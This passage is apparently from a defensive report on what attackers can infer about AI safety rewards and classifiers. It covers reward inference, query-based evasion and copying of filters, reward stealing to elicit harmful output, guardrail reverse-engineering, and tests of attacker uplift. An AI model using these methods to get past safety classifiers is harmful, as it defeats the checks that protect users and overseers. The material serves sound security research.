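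Later work established exactly how much an observer can learn. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, first note that very little follows from watching a system that always takes its best action, because the observer never finds out how close the other actions came. They then consider a system that varies its actions, taking better ones more often according to the same exponential rule as above. Even if an observer knows the system's probabilities perfectly, the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ could be any function of the form

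$$f(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

Here $\lambda$ plays the same role as $\beta$, $T$ is the probability that the action leads to state $s'$, and $\gamma$ is how much the system discounts the future. The observer can choose any number $v(s)$ for each state and still get a reward that produces the same behaviour.

Behaviour alone can't determine the rewards because there are more rewards than independent observations. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour ran experiments on a grid of 36 cells with four possible moves in each, so there are 144 rewards to find. The probabilities of the four moves in each cell must add up to one, so each cell gives only three independent observations, or 108 in total. That leaves 36 numbers undetermined, one per cell.

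To interpret these free numbers, suppose someone gives a robot 5 points whenever it enters a certain cell and takes away 5 points when it leaves. If the robot doesn't discount the future and never stops in that cell, the gain and loss cancel and its route stays the same. An observer therefore can't tell whether the robot enters a cell for a reward there or for what it can reach afterwards. Economists who study how people make decisions over time encountered this problem earlier, and *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces the result to a 2002 paper by Magnac and Thesmar.

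A chat model that answers a single question is easier to interpret because no later state follows the answer. The last term therefore disappears, leaving only one unknown constant per prompt, as in the two-model calculation. With an AI agent that takes many steps, an observer may see that it avoids a step without learning whether the step itself has a low reward or leads to something that does.

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that changing the rewards for behaviour that never occurs does not affect what an observer sees, as long as the behaviour still doesn't occur. This limits what an attacker can learn about a well-trained safety reward, because the system almost never takes the actions that the reward penalises most.

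An observer can remove much of the ambiguity about a system's reward by watching the system in different conditions. Cao and colleagues proved that observing behaviour in two sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount rates, determines the reward up to a single constant. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives methods for choosing environments so that the observer needs fewer demonstrations. An attacker who can put an agent into situations of their own design is therefore better placed to infer its reward than one who only watches it.

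These theorems describe an ideal observer who knows how the environment works, how much the agent discounts the future and how its choices vary with reward. In practice, an observer also has to estimate the agent's probabilities from limited data. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives error bounds for that case, but only for one particular reward among those that fit. An attacker studying a commercial AI agent would know much less than the ideal observer, so the results are best read as an upper limit on what behaviour reveals.

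### Forbidden or merely costly

Constraint inference methods usually assume the system's goal is known and infer only its rules. Even then, a system may avoid an action because a rule forbids it or because the action would reduce its reward too much, and the two can look the same.

Suppose a robot crosses a grid and loses 1 point per step. The direct route has four steps and passes through cell X, and a detour around X has six. The robot chooses between them with probabilities proportional to $\exp(-\text{points lost})$. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) assumes this rule for its agents. If the robot loses an extra $c$ points for entering X, it crosses X on a fraction $1/(1+e^{c-2})$ of trips. The table gives the results for three penalties and a ban, and also for a 12-step detour.

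| Cell X | Trips through X, 6-step detour | Trips through X, 12-step detour |
|---|---|---|
| Costs 3 extra | 27% | 99% |
| Costs 5 extra | 4.7% | 95% |
| Costs 10 extra | 0.03% | 12% |
| Forbidden | 0% | 0% |

When the short detour is open, an observer who watched 100 trips would easily recognise a penalty of 3 for crossing X. A penalty of 10 would almost certainly look like a ban, because the robot crosses X only about once in 3,000 trips. Blocking the short detour lets the observer tell the two apart, because the robot then crosses X on about one trip in eight under that penalty but still never crosses it under a ban.

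Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a general version of this. Under standard assumptions, a system that obeys a constraint behaves exactly like an unconstrained one whose reward includes a suitable penalty, as long as the environment stays the same. In one of their examples, a system chooses between actions worth 0 and 2, and a rule limits the better action to 75% of choices, which is exactly how often the system takes it. An observer who doesn't know the rule would calculate that the actions' rewards differ by $\ln 3$, or about 1.1, and would wrongly predict how the system behaves once the rule is lifted. An observer who knows the rule learns only that the difference is at least 1.1.

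A chat system can both discourage answers and block them. Training with a KL penalty can make an answer unlikely but not impossible, because $\exp(r/\beta)$ is never zero, however low the reward. A separate safety classifier blocks everything that scores above its threshold, however strongly the chat model favours the answer. Users may see a similar refusal in either case. The difference matters to an attacker because changing the context may be enough to elicit a discouraged answer, while getting past the classifier requires content that it scores differently. Studying a classifier by querying it directly is a separate problem with its own methods.

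Scobee and Sastry also find constraints by comparing observed routes with expected ones, but they judge each possible constraint by how probable it makes the observed routes. Forbidding a cell that no observed route used makes those routes more probable because it removes some of the alternatives. Using this test alone would forbid everything the system was not seen to do. To avoid that, they add one constraint at a time, choosing the one that rules out the largest share of expected routes without ruling out any observed one, and stop when another constraint would improve the fit only slightly.

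In one test on a simulated nine-by-nine grid, the agent had to get from the bottom left corner to the bottom right. From 100 demonstrations, the method found most of the rules but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. An agent heading right has almost no reason to make that move, so not seeing it was no evidence of a ban. With fewer than 10 demonstrations and a loose stopping criterion, the method could match the observed behaviour closely and still infer many rules that didn't exist.

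The researchers also recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. The method correctly detected an obstacle in the middle of the space, although it marked only some of the cells the obstacle covered and wrongly marked three others. This is encouraging for a method that used only people's paths, but the setting was simple, and the researchers had already learned the walkers' goal by watching people cross the same space without the obstacle.

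The method also can't learn a rule that any demonstration breaks, which matters for AI systems. Even if a chat model refuses a type of request 99% of the time, a single compliant answer in the data prevents the method from inferring a ban. Other methods allow for exceptions. A survey of the field by Liu and colleagues distinguishes hard constraints from soft ones, which permit occasional violations as long as the average cost stays below a limit. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) estimates a probability distribution over possible constraints instead of a single answer, which shows how uncertain the inference is.

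Observing several tasks helps reveal constraints. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) describes a method for finding one constraint that explains behaviour across many tasks. A robot that avoids a cell on the way to one destination may have a better route, but if it avoids the cell on the way to ten destinations, a rule or a very high penalty is more likely.

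An inferred constraint is useful to an attacker for predicting what the system will do in cases they haven't observed, but the inference is weakest in those cases. The system may never have had a reason to do what a rule forbids, so its behaviour wouldn't reveal the rule. A penalty that the system would accept for a large enough reward may also look like a ban. A list of inferred constraints is therefore likely to help an attacker less than the developer's written policy would.

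### An attempt to steal a safety reward

In *Reward Stealing Attack on Large Language Models*, Qian, Zhou and colleagues (2026) inferred a safety reward from one chat model's answers. With access to token probabilities, they then used that reward in reverse to obtain harmful output from that model and several others. This is direct evidence that reversing a reward can work on text without a leaked reward model, but it is less clear how much the inferred reward helped.

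The researchers compared their attack with five existing ones on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. These are the results for three mid-sized models, with severity on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Model attacked | Success with the inferred reward | Success of the best rival | Lead in points | Average severity with the inferred reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.0% | 83.5% | 2.5 | 3.22 |
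| Gemma 7B | 81.5% | 81.0% | 0.5 | 1.65 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 62.5% | 52.0% | 10.5 | 2.13 |

The attack's lead over the best rival is more informative than its success rate, because an attacker could use the rival without inferring any reward. On Gemma, the HarmBench lead of 0.5 points is negligible. It may reflect a single request, since all the HarmBench percentages are multiples of 0.5, as they would be with 200 requests. On AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, the attack tied with the best rival on Llama, trailed by 1.1 points on Gemma and led by 24.2 on Qwen. Its HarmBench leads on three larger models ranged from 2.5 to 17.5 points. The method therefore seems at least competitive with existing attacks, and clearly better on some models.

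The success rates overstate the harm. Qian and colleagues counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a success, even if it was evasive or useless. They also had a language model rate severity, where 1 means a refusal or redirection and 2 means a warning or general information with nothing clearly objectionable. Gemma's average severity was only 1.65, despite a success rate of 81.5%. If that average includes the refusals, and each of those scored 1, the successful answers would still average only about 1.8. The Llama result is more worrying, since an average of 3.22 means that many answers did engage with the request. The attack also had a higher average severity than every rival attack on all three models, so its advantage doesn't come only from how the researchers counted refusals.

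The threat is further limited because the attack needs token probabilities from the target model. Anyone can obtain these from a model with public weights, but many commercial services restrict or withhold them. On GPT-4o, an older commercial model that exposed some of these probabilities, the attack succeeded on 15.5% of HarmBench requests, compared with 8.5% for the one rival tested. Attackers have other options against models with public weights. Qian and colleagues cite earlier work in which retraining on a small amount of data removed a model's safeguards.

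The researchers also probably did not recover the reward the developer used. As they acknowledge, many rewards fit the same answers, and they chose among them with a standard rule that favours the least specific explanation. They show that the inferred reward scores safe answers high and harmful ones low, but many other rewards would do the same. When a simpler classifier replaced the inferred reward, the success rate fell from 86.0% to 76.0% of requests for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 60.5% to 38.0% for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. The inference step therefore helped, but on Llama most of the success came from a basic ability to tell safe answers from harmful ones.

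The reward inferred from a Meta model alone worked on models from Meta, Google and Alibaba. That suggests it captured something common to safety training in general rather than one company's private judgements. If so, withholding a particular reward model does little to prevent this kind of attack, since an attacker can infer a usable substitute from a public model. A developer's actual reward model might still rank harmful answers more accurately than the substitute, but the study doesn't test that because none of its attackers had the real one.

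## What a deployed model's scores and verdicts reveal

A deployed safety model judges every input it receives, so an attacker who can send it inputs can learn about it more directly than by observing the wider system. The attacker can use these judgements to train a surrogate model, and needs fewer scores than verdicts because each score reveals far more.

### What an attacker learns from one answer

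A linear classifier is the simplest case. It gives each feature of the input a weight and adds up the weights of the features that are present. In a spam filter, $x_i$ might be 1 if a message contains word $i$ and 0 if it doesn't:

$$s(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b, \qquad \text{block if } s(x) \geq \tau$$

A model with 100 features has 101 unknown numbers, the 100 weights and the constant $b$. Each exact score gives one equation, so 101 scores are enough if no equation follows from the others. An input with none of the features gives $b$, and 100 more inputs, each with a different single feature, give the weights. The attacker can then calculate the score of any input without querying the model again. A classifier that reports a probability is no safer, since the attacker can convert the probability back into $s(x)$.

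A verdict carries at most one bit of information. Suppose an attacker has one allowed input and one blocked input, and can move gradually from the first to the second. The verdict on the midpoint shows which half contains the threshold, the next verdict shows which quarter, and so on. To shrink a gap of length $G$ to length $\eta$, the attacker needs

$$\left\lceil \log_2 \frac{G}{\eta} \right\rceil$$

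verdicts, which is ten for one part in a thousand.

At ten verdicts per feature, copying a linear classifier with 100 features takes about 1,000 verdicts, roughly ten times as many answers as with scores. Hiding the scores therefore makes copying harder but doesn't prevent it. The attacker gets the weights only relative to one another, because doubling every weight, the constant and the threshold leaves all the verdicts unchanged. But relative weights are enough to rank inputs, which is what reversal requires. With more complicated models, an attacker could know the whole boundary and still not know which of two blocked items scores higher.

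A verdict gives an attacker a full bit of information only if they thought both outcomes were equally likely. If they could have predicted it with 99% confidence, they gain about 0.08 bits on average. An attacker who sends random messages to a filter that blocks very few of them therefore learns little from each verdict.

### Evading a classifier without copying it

An attacker who only wants to get one message through doesn't need a copy. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, analysed this problem for an attacker who sees only verdicts. The attacker starts from the message they would most like to send, $x^a$, and each change to it has a cost:

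$$a(x) = \sum_i a_i \,\lvert x_i - x_i^a \rvert$$

A spammer loses more by removing the product's name than by removing most other words. The attacker wants a message that the filter allows, with close to the smallest possible loss. Lowd and Meek count the attack as efficient if the number of verdicts it needs grows only polynomially with the number of features.

They proved that if a linear classifier's features are continuous, an attacker can efficiently get as close to the lowest cost as they like. The attacker estimates the weights with line searches like the one above, then changes only the feature with the largest weight relative to its cost, because changing any other feature would lower the score less for the same cost.

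Features that are only present or absent make copying much harder. Suppose three words have weights of 6, 10 and 14, a fourth has a weight of 1, and the filter blocks totals above 15. The fourth word changes the verdict only if the other words in the message add up to exactly 15. No combination of 6, 10 and 14 does, so the fourth word never changes the verdict. With thousands of words, checking whether such a combination exists is NP-complete, so it probably has no efficient general solution.

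Evasion is still feasible because the attacker has no use for a word that never changes a verdict. Lowd and Meek proved that, if all changes count equally, an attacker can efficiently find an allowed message with at most twice the minimum number of changes.

They tested this on two kinds of linear spam filter, which they trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages with almost 290,000 features. The filters were strict and blocked 10% of legitimate mail. The simulated attacker could add or remove only words from a limited list. These are the medians over 1,000 runs for each combination:

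| Filter | Words the attacker could use | Words changed | Verdicts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 23,000 from a dictionary | 23 | 261,000 |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 most common | 34 | 25,000 |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 at random | 31 | 23,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 23,000 from a dictionary | 10 | 119,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 1,000 most common | 12 | 10,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 1,000 at random | 12 | 9,000 |

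No successful run used more than 1.5 times the minimum number of changes. The medians exclude runs in which the attacker never found a first word that affected the verdict (16% for naive Bayes and 28% for maximum entropy). Lowd and Meek removed some unnecessary queries, but they designed the method to be easy to analyse rather than to use as few queries as possible. They wrote that an attacker could need significantly fewer, especially one who knew about spam.

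If the model had returned exact scores, an attacker could have used 1,001 of them to work out the weight of every word in one of the shorter lists, and could then have disguised any number of messages. The attacker in the experiment saw only verdicts, and needed 9 to 25 times as many to disguise one message.

*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2012) extends the theory to classifiers for which either the blocked inputs or the allowed ones form a convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two members stays inside the set. These include linear classifiers and many systems that flag anything too far from normal behaviour. Copying the boundary of a general convex set can take a number of queries exponential in the number of features, but the paper proves that a polynomial number is enough to find an allowed input with nearly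 the lowest cost, if costs add up feature by feature as in the formula above.

The difference arises because a copy has to be right everywhere, while an evader needs only one suitable input that gets through. Suppose the blocked set is convex and every change of a certain size to a single feature still gets blocked. A combination of changes with the same total size lies between those blocked points, so it gets blocked too. The attacker therefore only has to test each feature in two directions. For 100 features and ten halvings of the search range, Nelson and colleagues' bound is about 1,800 verdicts. They also prove that no method can guarantee success with fewer than 100.

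The result depends heavily on how the attacker measures cost. If cost is ordinary straight-line distance and the blocked set is convex, coming within a factor $1+\epsilon$ of the minimum can take at least

$$\left(\frac{(1+\epsilon)^2}{(1+\epsilon)^2 - 1}\right)^{(D-2)/2}$$

verdicts for $D$ features. With 100 features, that is about 1.3 million verdicts to come within a factor of two and about 3 trillion to come within 50%. These numbers are less reassuring than they look. They describe the worst case over all convex sets, and they apply only to an attacker who insists on a nearly minimal change. Many attackers would accept a larger one.

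### Why the guarantees weaken for language

A search by halving needs inputs that the attacker can adjust gradually. Images come close, because an attacker can make a pixel slightly lighter, but there is no word halfway between "kill" and "stop". This difference probably helps to explain why NIST's estimate of fewer than 1,000 queries, which comes largely from research on images, is much lower than the numbers in the spam experiment.

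Text also has far more features than the examples above. If a classifier reads 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are five million combinations of token and position. A neural classifier converts these into a shorter list of internal numbers, and its boundary may be fairly simple in terms of those numbers. But the attacker can't set the numbers directly and has to find a text that produces them. Nelson and colleagues mention this problem for email and call it generally difficult.

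There is also no reason to expect the set of blocked texts to be convex, and it isn't clear what convexity would mean for sentences. The model may block "kill" on its own but allow "kill a Python process", so testing words one at a time doesn't show how the model will treat them in combination.

The number of words changed is a poor measure of an attacker's effort. The attacker needs the reworded request to still get a useful answer, and a complete rewording may preserve the request's intent even though changing a single word can ruin it. For example, Karne's most indirect wordings got most of the same harmful requests past Llama Guard 3. Those rewordings would rate as difficult by the theorems' measure, but they take an attacker very little effort.

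So the theorems leave open whether an attacker can evade a language classifier efficiently. The strongest evidence that classifiers may be unsafe comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute, whose paper *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports that an automated attack using only verdicts got past deployed classifiers from both Anthropic and OpenAI. The attack took months to develop and hundreds of thousands of queries to run, and the institute used accounts that were exempt from bans. The result shows that verdicts contain enough information for evasion, but not that an ordinary customer could collect that many before being banned.

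### Fidelity and usefulness

People who study extraction often report how closely a surrogate matches the original. This is its fidelity, the share of test inputs on which the two give the same verdict. An attacker who wants evasion cares about something else, namely whether the harmful inputs that get past the surrogate also get past the original. If $c$ is the original and $\hat{c}$ the surrogate, the two quantities are

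$$\text{fidelity} = P\big[\hat{c}(x) = c(x)\big], \qquad \text{usefulness} = P\big[c(x) = \text{allow} \mid \hat{c}(x) = \text{allow},\ x \text{ harmful}\big]$$

They can differ greatly. Suppose a test set contains 900 harmless requests and 100 harmful ones, and the original classifier allows all the harmless requests and 10 of the harmful ones. An attacker has made two surrogates:

| | Surrogate A | Surrogate B |
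|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests it wrongly blocks | 0 | 200 |
| Harmful requests it allows | 30 | 5 |
| Of those, how many the original also allows | 6 | 5 |
| Fidelity | 97.2% | 79.5% |
| Usefulness | 20% | 100% |

The original blocks four out of five requests that get past surrogate A, even though A looks like the better copy. Picking harmful requests at random would succeed 10% of the time, so A raises the attacker's success rate by 10 percentage points. Surrogate B misclassifies a fifth of all requests but has still learned one real gap in the original.

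Fidelity on ordinary inputs is also a poor guide to a surrogate's usefulness, because an attacker searches for harmful requests that the surrogate scores as safe. Such a search tends to pick out the surrogate's own mistakes. The toxicity search had the same problem with molecules that the predictor overrated. The surrogate will then be less useful than its average accuracy suggests, unless the original makes the same mistakes, as it may well do if both started from similar language models or learned from similar data.

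Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025) illustrate the distinction in *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-Engineering Attack*. They used ordinary query access to the commercial chatbots ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3 to train surrogates that reached a "rule matching rate" above 0.92, for less than $85 in fees. Fees that low would deter almost nobody, but it is less clear what the surrogates copied.

The paper describes its target as a guardrail, a component that modifies or rejects the chat model's answers. But the researchers could query only the finished products, where refusals by a separate filter and by the chat model can look alike. The surrogate learns from both without distinguishing them, so it copies the whole product's refusal decisions. That could still help someone predict what the product will refuse, but it wouldn't show which component to target.

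The 0.92 measures agreement on multiple-choice questions about values, in nine areas of philosophy and ethics, not agreement about what to block. The surrogate began as Llama 3.1 8B, a chat model from Meta that had already been through safety training, so some of the agreement probably existed before the copying started. On jailbreak prompts, the two models matched much less closely. Llama Guard scored ChatGPT's answers 0.025 for toxicity and the surrogate's 0.201, about eight times as high.

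Yao and colleagues argue that a surrogate would make later jailbreaks easier, but they didn't measure any bypasses. They tested "transferability" by training the surrogate on one set of prompts and testing it on another. They didn't try inputs that defeat the surrogate on ChatGPT. The study is good evidence that imitating a product's values takes few resources, but it doesn't show how useful the imitation is.

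### The Proofpoint spam filter

An email filter from the security company Proofpoint scored each message and wrote details of the scoring into the message's headers, the technical lines that mail programs normally hide. Customers used the headers to see why the filter had treated a message as it did. Outsiders could sometimes see them too by writing to an address that didn't exist, because a mail server behind the filter could return the message with the headers attached.

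In 2019 Landers and Pearce, two consultants at Silent Break Security, collected those scores, trained a copycat model on them and studied the copy to learn what the filter favoured. They presented the work in *42*, a talk at the security conference DerbyCon. The following March, the National Vulnerability Database, the US government's catalogue of software flaws, listed the problem. Its entry, *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), states that these insights let an attacker write emails that receive better scores, "with a goal of delivering malicious emails".

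The catalogue entry doesn't record whether such emails arrived, but AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, records that the live system didn't detect the researchers' malicious emails. This is therefore a rare documented case of a surrogate that was useful as well as faithful. But the AVID record doesn't include how many emails got through, or how many would have without the copy, so it can't show how much the copy helped.

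Proofpoint thought the problem was minor. In Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020), the company rated its severity at 3.7 out of 10, which counts as low. It gave several reasons:

- The copied score was an intermediate value that the product did not use directly to block spam.
- The company updated its spam rules every five minutes.
- The vast majority of customers also ran a second engine, which updated in real time and scored messages differently for each recipient.
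- The affected engine only detected spam, and other parts of the product looked for viruses and malware.

The standard severity scale has separate entries for lost confidentiality, integrity and availability. Proofpoint entered a small loss of confidentiality, for the exposed information, and no loss of integrity. The integrity entry is debatable because NIST's taxonomy classifies evasion as a violation of integrity. Entering a small loss of integrity would raise the rating to 4.8, or medium, which seems more accurate if AVID is right that emails got through.

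The five-minute updates are a much better defence when the attacker can see only verdicts, not scores. For a linear filter with 1,000 words, collecting 1,001 scores within five minutes takes between three and four messages a second, which is feasible. Collecting 25,000 verdicts in that time would take more than 80 a second, which a mail system would be likely to notice. But an old copy would remain useful if an update left the weights of most words alone, as a rule against the latest spam campaign might. In 2005, Lowd and Meek asked whether knowledge that defeats a filter today would be "of any use tomorrow", but left the question open.

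The second engine is a stronger defence against copying. When the score depends on the recipient, a copy trained on scores from one mailbox may mispredict the scores for mail to the person the attacker wants to reach. This makes the copy less useful without necessarily reducing its fidelity, since it could still match the engine perfectly on the mailbox that produced its training data.

Proofpoint recommended that customers reject mail to nonexistent addresses before it could bounce. It also told them they could turn off the score headers without affecting the product's performance, so blocking spam had never required exposing the scores. Customers who wanted the scores for their own monitoring could have received them somewhere senders couldn't access.

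### A rival's model as a grader

Some deployed models give scores when users ask for them. A general chat model will grade an answer against a list of criteria, and a developer can use the grades to train another model, as they would use scores from a reward model.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic alleges that three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its chat model, Claude, for distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Most of the activity it describes involved coding, reasoning and the use of software tools. But Anthropic reports that DeepSeek's more than 150,000 exchanges included grading tasks "that made Claude function as a reward model for reinforcement learning".

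The account comes from one side of a commercial dispute. Anthropic attributes the campaigns to the three companies "with high confidence", on evidence such as internet addresses and request metadata that outsiders can't check. Fortune (2026) raises the question of where theft ends and standard industry practice begins. Anthropic describes distillation as a widely used and legitimate method, but objects to rivals distilling its models through false accounts and against its terms of service.

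The amount of grading is also uncertain. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls DeepSeek's use quite small by the standards of training a language model. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges made up about 1% of those Anthropic counted, and only some involved grading. Even if every exchange had produced a grade on a ten-point scale, the grades would contain at most about 500,000 bits, or 62 kilobytes. The small amount of data is less of an obstacle to training a reward model, which usually starts as a language model that can already read and compare answers, so the grades only have to teach it which answers to prefer.

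The grades also needn't reveal Anthropic's own reward model. Whoever requests the grades writes the criteria, so the grades show how Claude applies someone else's standards. Inferring a reward from a chat model's answers is different, because the observer tries to recover the preferences that the model's developer trained into it. If the grading criteria concern code quality, a model trained on the grades would contain almost nothing about safety. Anthropic doesn't report DeepSeek's criteria.

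Someone could still use a grader for reversal by asking it to rate how harmful answers are, because the ratings provide the ranking that reversal requires. Withholding a reward model's weights or hiding a safety classifier's scores doesn't prevent this if the company also sells access to a chat model that grades text on request. Anthropic's report doesn't mention anyone using Claude this way. Many other models can grade text, including ones that anyone can download and run privately, so an attacker would gain from using Claude only to the extent that it judges harm more accurately than those models do.

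## How to measure what an attacker gains

Uplift is a comparison between attackers who have an artifact, such as a leaked classifier, and equally capable attackers who don't. If $p_1$ is the share of attempts that succeed with the artifact and $p_0$ the share that succeed without it, the uplift is

$$p_1 - p_0$$

A 12% success rate with a stolen classifier would be alarming if the same people would have managed 1% without it, but unimportant if they would have managed 11%.

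*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to chat models, comparing people who have AI help with people who have only ordinary tools such as web search. It uses the ratio $p_1/p_0$ instead of the difference. Ratios are easier to compare across tasks, but a rise from 0.1% to 0.5% has the same ratio as a rise from 10% to 50%, so it is best to report the difference too. Its review of studies by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta found small samples, missing control groups and inconsistent methods. Nobody appears to have published a test that compares attackers with and without a leaked safety model.

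### Designing the test

A developer can run such a test on its own system, with testers it has authorised. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends five steps: state what the safeguards must achieve, describe them, gather evidence that they work, plan regular reassessments, and decide whether the evidence and the plan are good enough. It also recommends that outside organisations gather or check some of the evidence. The principles don't cover protection against model theft, so a developer has to adapt them for a leak. For example, it might require that novices with a classifier's leaked weights succeed at most 5 percentage points more often than novices with a public classifier. The developer should set that limit before the test, because it is easy to find reasons to accept a result afterwards.

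The test needs five groups of testers, or arms, which differ only in what they can see:

| Arm | What the testers have | What the arm helps to decide |
|---|---|---|
| No access | The live product, on the same terms as any customer | The baseline for the other arms |
| Verdicts | Also a way to send text to the classifier and see "allowed" or "blocked" | Whether to offer the classifier as a separate service |
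| Scores | The same, with the score for each text | Whether to hide the scores |
| Full weights | The live product and the classifier's file, to run privately | How much a leak would help |
| Related public model | The live product and a similar classifier that anyone can download | How much of that help attackers already have |

Testers in the no-access arm still see refusals, but some of these come from the chat model instead of the classifier. For a leak, the most informative comparison is between testers with the full weights and testers with the related public model. If both groups do equally well, the leaked weights add little beyond the public model, even if both groups do much better than the no-access arm.

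The testers in each arm need equal skill, time and money. If there are few testers, the developer can group people of similar experience and assign each group's members to arms at random. Everyone gets the same number of attempts on the live product, and hours spent learning to use the weights count towards a tester's total. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) recommends hiring contractors with a record of evading safeguards and paying them a bonus for success. The contractors shouldn't own shares in the developer, because they would then lose money if their success delayed a product.

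A test should also count the time an attacker would lose to account bans. Clymer and colleagues suggest leaving testers' accounts open, telling testers when they would have been banned, and adding the time it would take to get another account, which a separate team estimates. Bans matter especially for a leak because an attacker can't be banned for rehearsing on a private copy. A test that ignores bans therefore makes the weights look less useful than they would be to a real attacker.

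Reviewers then grade the answers for real harm without knowing which arm produced them. Clymer and colleagues score answers from 0 (no help at all) to 1 (as helpful as the same model's answers without safeguards). For the most dangerous subjects, the developer will have to use safer stand-in questions. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that results on these may not predict performance on the real task, and suggest first checking that the stand-ins predict results on other, similar tasks.

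That design measures evasion. For forged alarms, the outcome is the number of harmless messages that testers cause to be blocked, and for disclosure it is the number of protected items they recover correctly. For reversal, it is the difference in harm between the answers testers get by reversing the developer's reward model and those they get by reversing a public one.

### Reading the numbers

Suppose testers without the artifact succeed on 10 of 200 attempts and testers with it succeed on 24 of 200. The rates are 5% and 12%, so the uplift is 7 percentage points. With $n$ attempts in each arm, its standard error is

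$$\sqrt{\frac{p_0(1-p_0)}{n} + \frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.05 \times 0.95}{200} + \frac{0.12 \times 0.88}{200}} \approx 0.0277$$

Taking 1.96 standard errors on either side gives a 95% interval of about 1.6 to 12.4 points.

This would justify saying that the artifact probably helped these testers, and treating it as sensitive while the developer runs a larger test. The interval runs from about three to about 25 extra successes in 200 attempts, so the developer couldn't yet say that the artifact helped a lot. The result also wouldn't show that the artifact helps less skilled people, or that it adds anything to a free public model unless the control group had one.

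The uplift ratio is 2.4, with a 95% interval of about 1.2 to 4.9. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold increase as an example of the smallest effect a safety test should be able to detect. The result is reassuring by that standard, but a developer whose classifier guards against mass-casualty weapons might reasonably worry about a much smaller increase.

The calculation assumes that all 400 attempts are independent. This is unlikely, since few developers can recruit 400 skilled testers. If each arm has 20 people making ten attempts each, one talented person affects ten results. With a correlation of 0.1 between attempts by the same person, the variance is $1 + 9 \times 0.1 = 1.9$ times as large. The interval then runs from about −0.5 to 14.5 points, so the artifact may not have helped at all.

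Even with independent attempts, a test of this size would miss a true rise from 5% to 12% more than a quarter of the time. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters, because missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm. That would take about 400 attempts per arm here, though fewer than 80 would be enough for a rise from 5% to 25%. They also warn against treating "no significant difference" as evidence of safety. To claim that an artifact is harmless, a developer needs an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out any uplift above a preset limit.

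A single overall figure can also hide the result that matters most. Here is one way the same 10 and 24 successes could divide between four kinds of harm:

| Harm category | Successes without the artifact | Successes with the artifact |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 6 of 50 | 7 of 50 |
| Harassment | 3 of 50 | 4 of 50 |
| Malware | 1 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| Weapons | 0 of 50 | 12 of 50 |

Almost all the uplift is in the most dangerous category. The ratio there is infinite because the baseline was zero successes in 50 attempts. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a sign that the AI has given people a new ability, but with only 50 attempts, the true baseline rate could be nearly 6%, which would make the ratio about 4. If the gain had been spread evenly across categories, it would have been too small to detect in any of them. For example, a rise from 3 to 6 successes in 50 has a confidence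 interval of about −5 to 17 percentage points.

Success rates also depend on how long testers have. Clymer and colleagues record how many requests each tester fulfils as the hours pass, then combine those curves with an estimate of how long real attackers would keep trying. This simplified example has 100 would-be attackers:

| Gives up after | People | Chance of success without the file | Chance of success with the file |
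|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 90 | 0% | 2% |
| 50 hours | 9 | 10% | 30% |
| 200 hours | 1 | 50% | 60% |

The expected number of successful attackers rises from 1.4 to 5.1. A test that gave everyone 200 hours would show the success rate rising only from 50% to 60%, because the file mostly helps people who would otherwise give up. The method's weak point is the people column, which Clymer and colleagues would fill in by surveying experts, who have little data on how long real attackers persist.

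### What existing tests measured

The best evidence on attackers without access comes from Anthropic's tests of its Constitutional Classifiers. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype over two months, and 183 actively took part. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly all harmful questions in a subject. The test used ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it earned at least half the marks that a model without safeguards would earn on a checklist of details. The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417), and none of their 113 reports answered all ten questions. When answers had to be as detailed as the unguarded model's, no report answered more than five.

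The prototype was too strict to deploy, since it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. The participants also knew more than an ordinary customer would, because Sharma and colleagues had described the system's design to them and, for most of the programme, told them which answers had passed before letting them try again.

A public challenge in February 2025 tested another version with eight questions. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody answered all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants then did, one of them with what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak. Each of the four needed at least 33 hours, and the average was 50, according to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025). A real attacker would have no automatic grader to confirm each correct answer, and Anthropic could update the classifiers during a real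 attack, which it chose not to do during the challenge.

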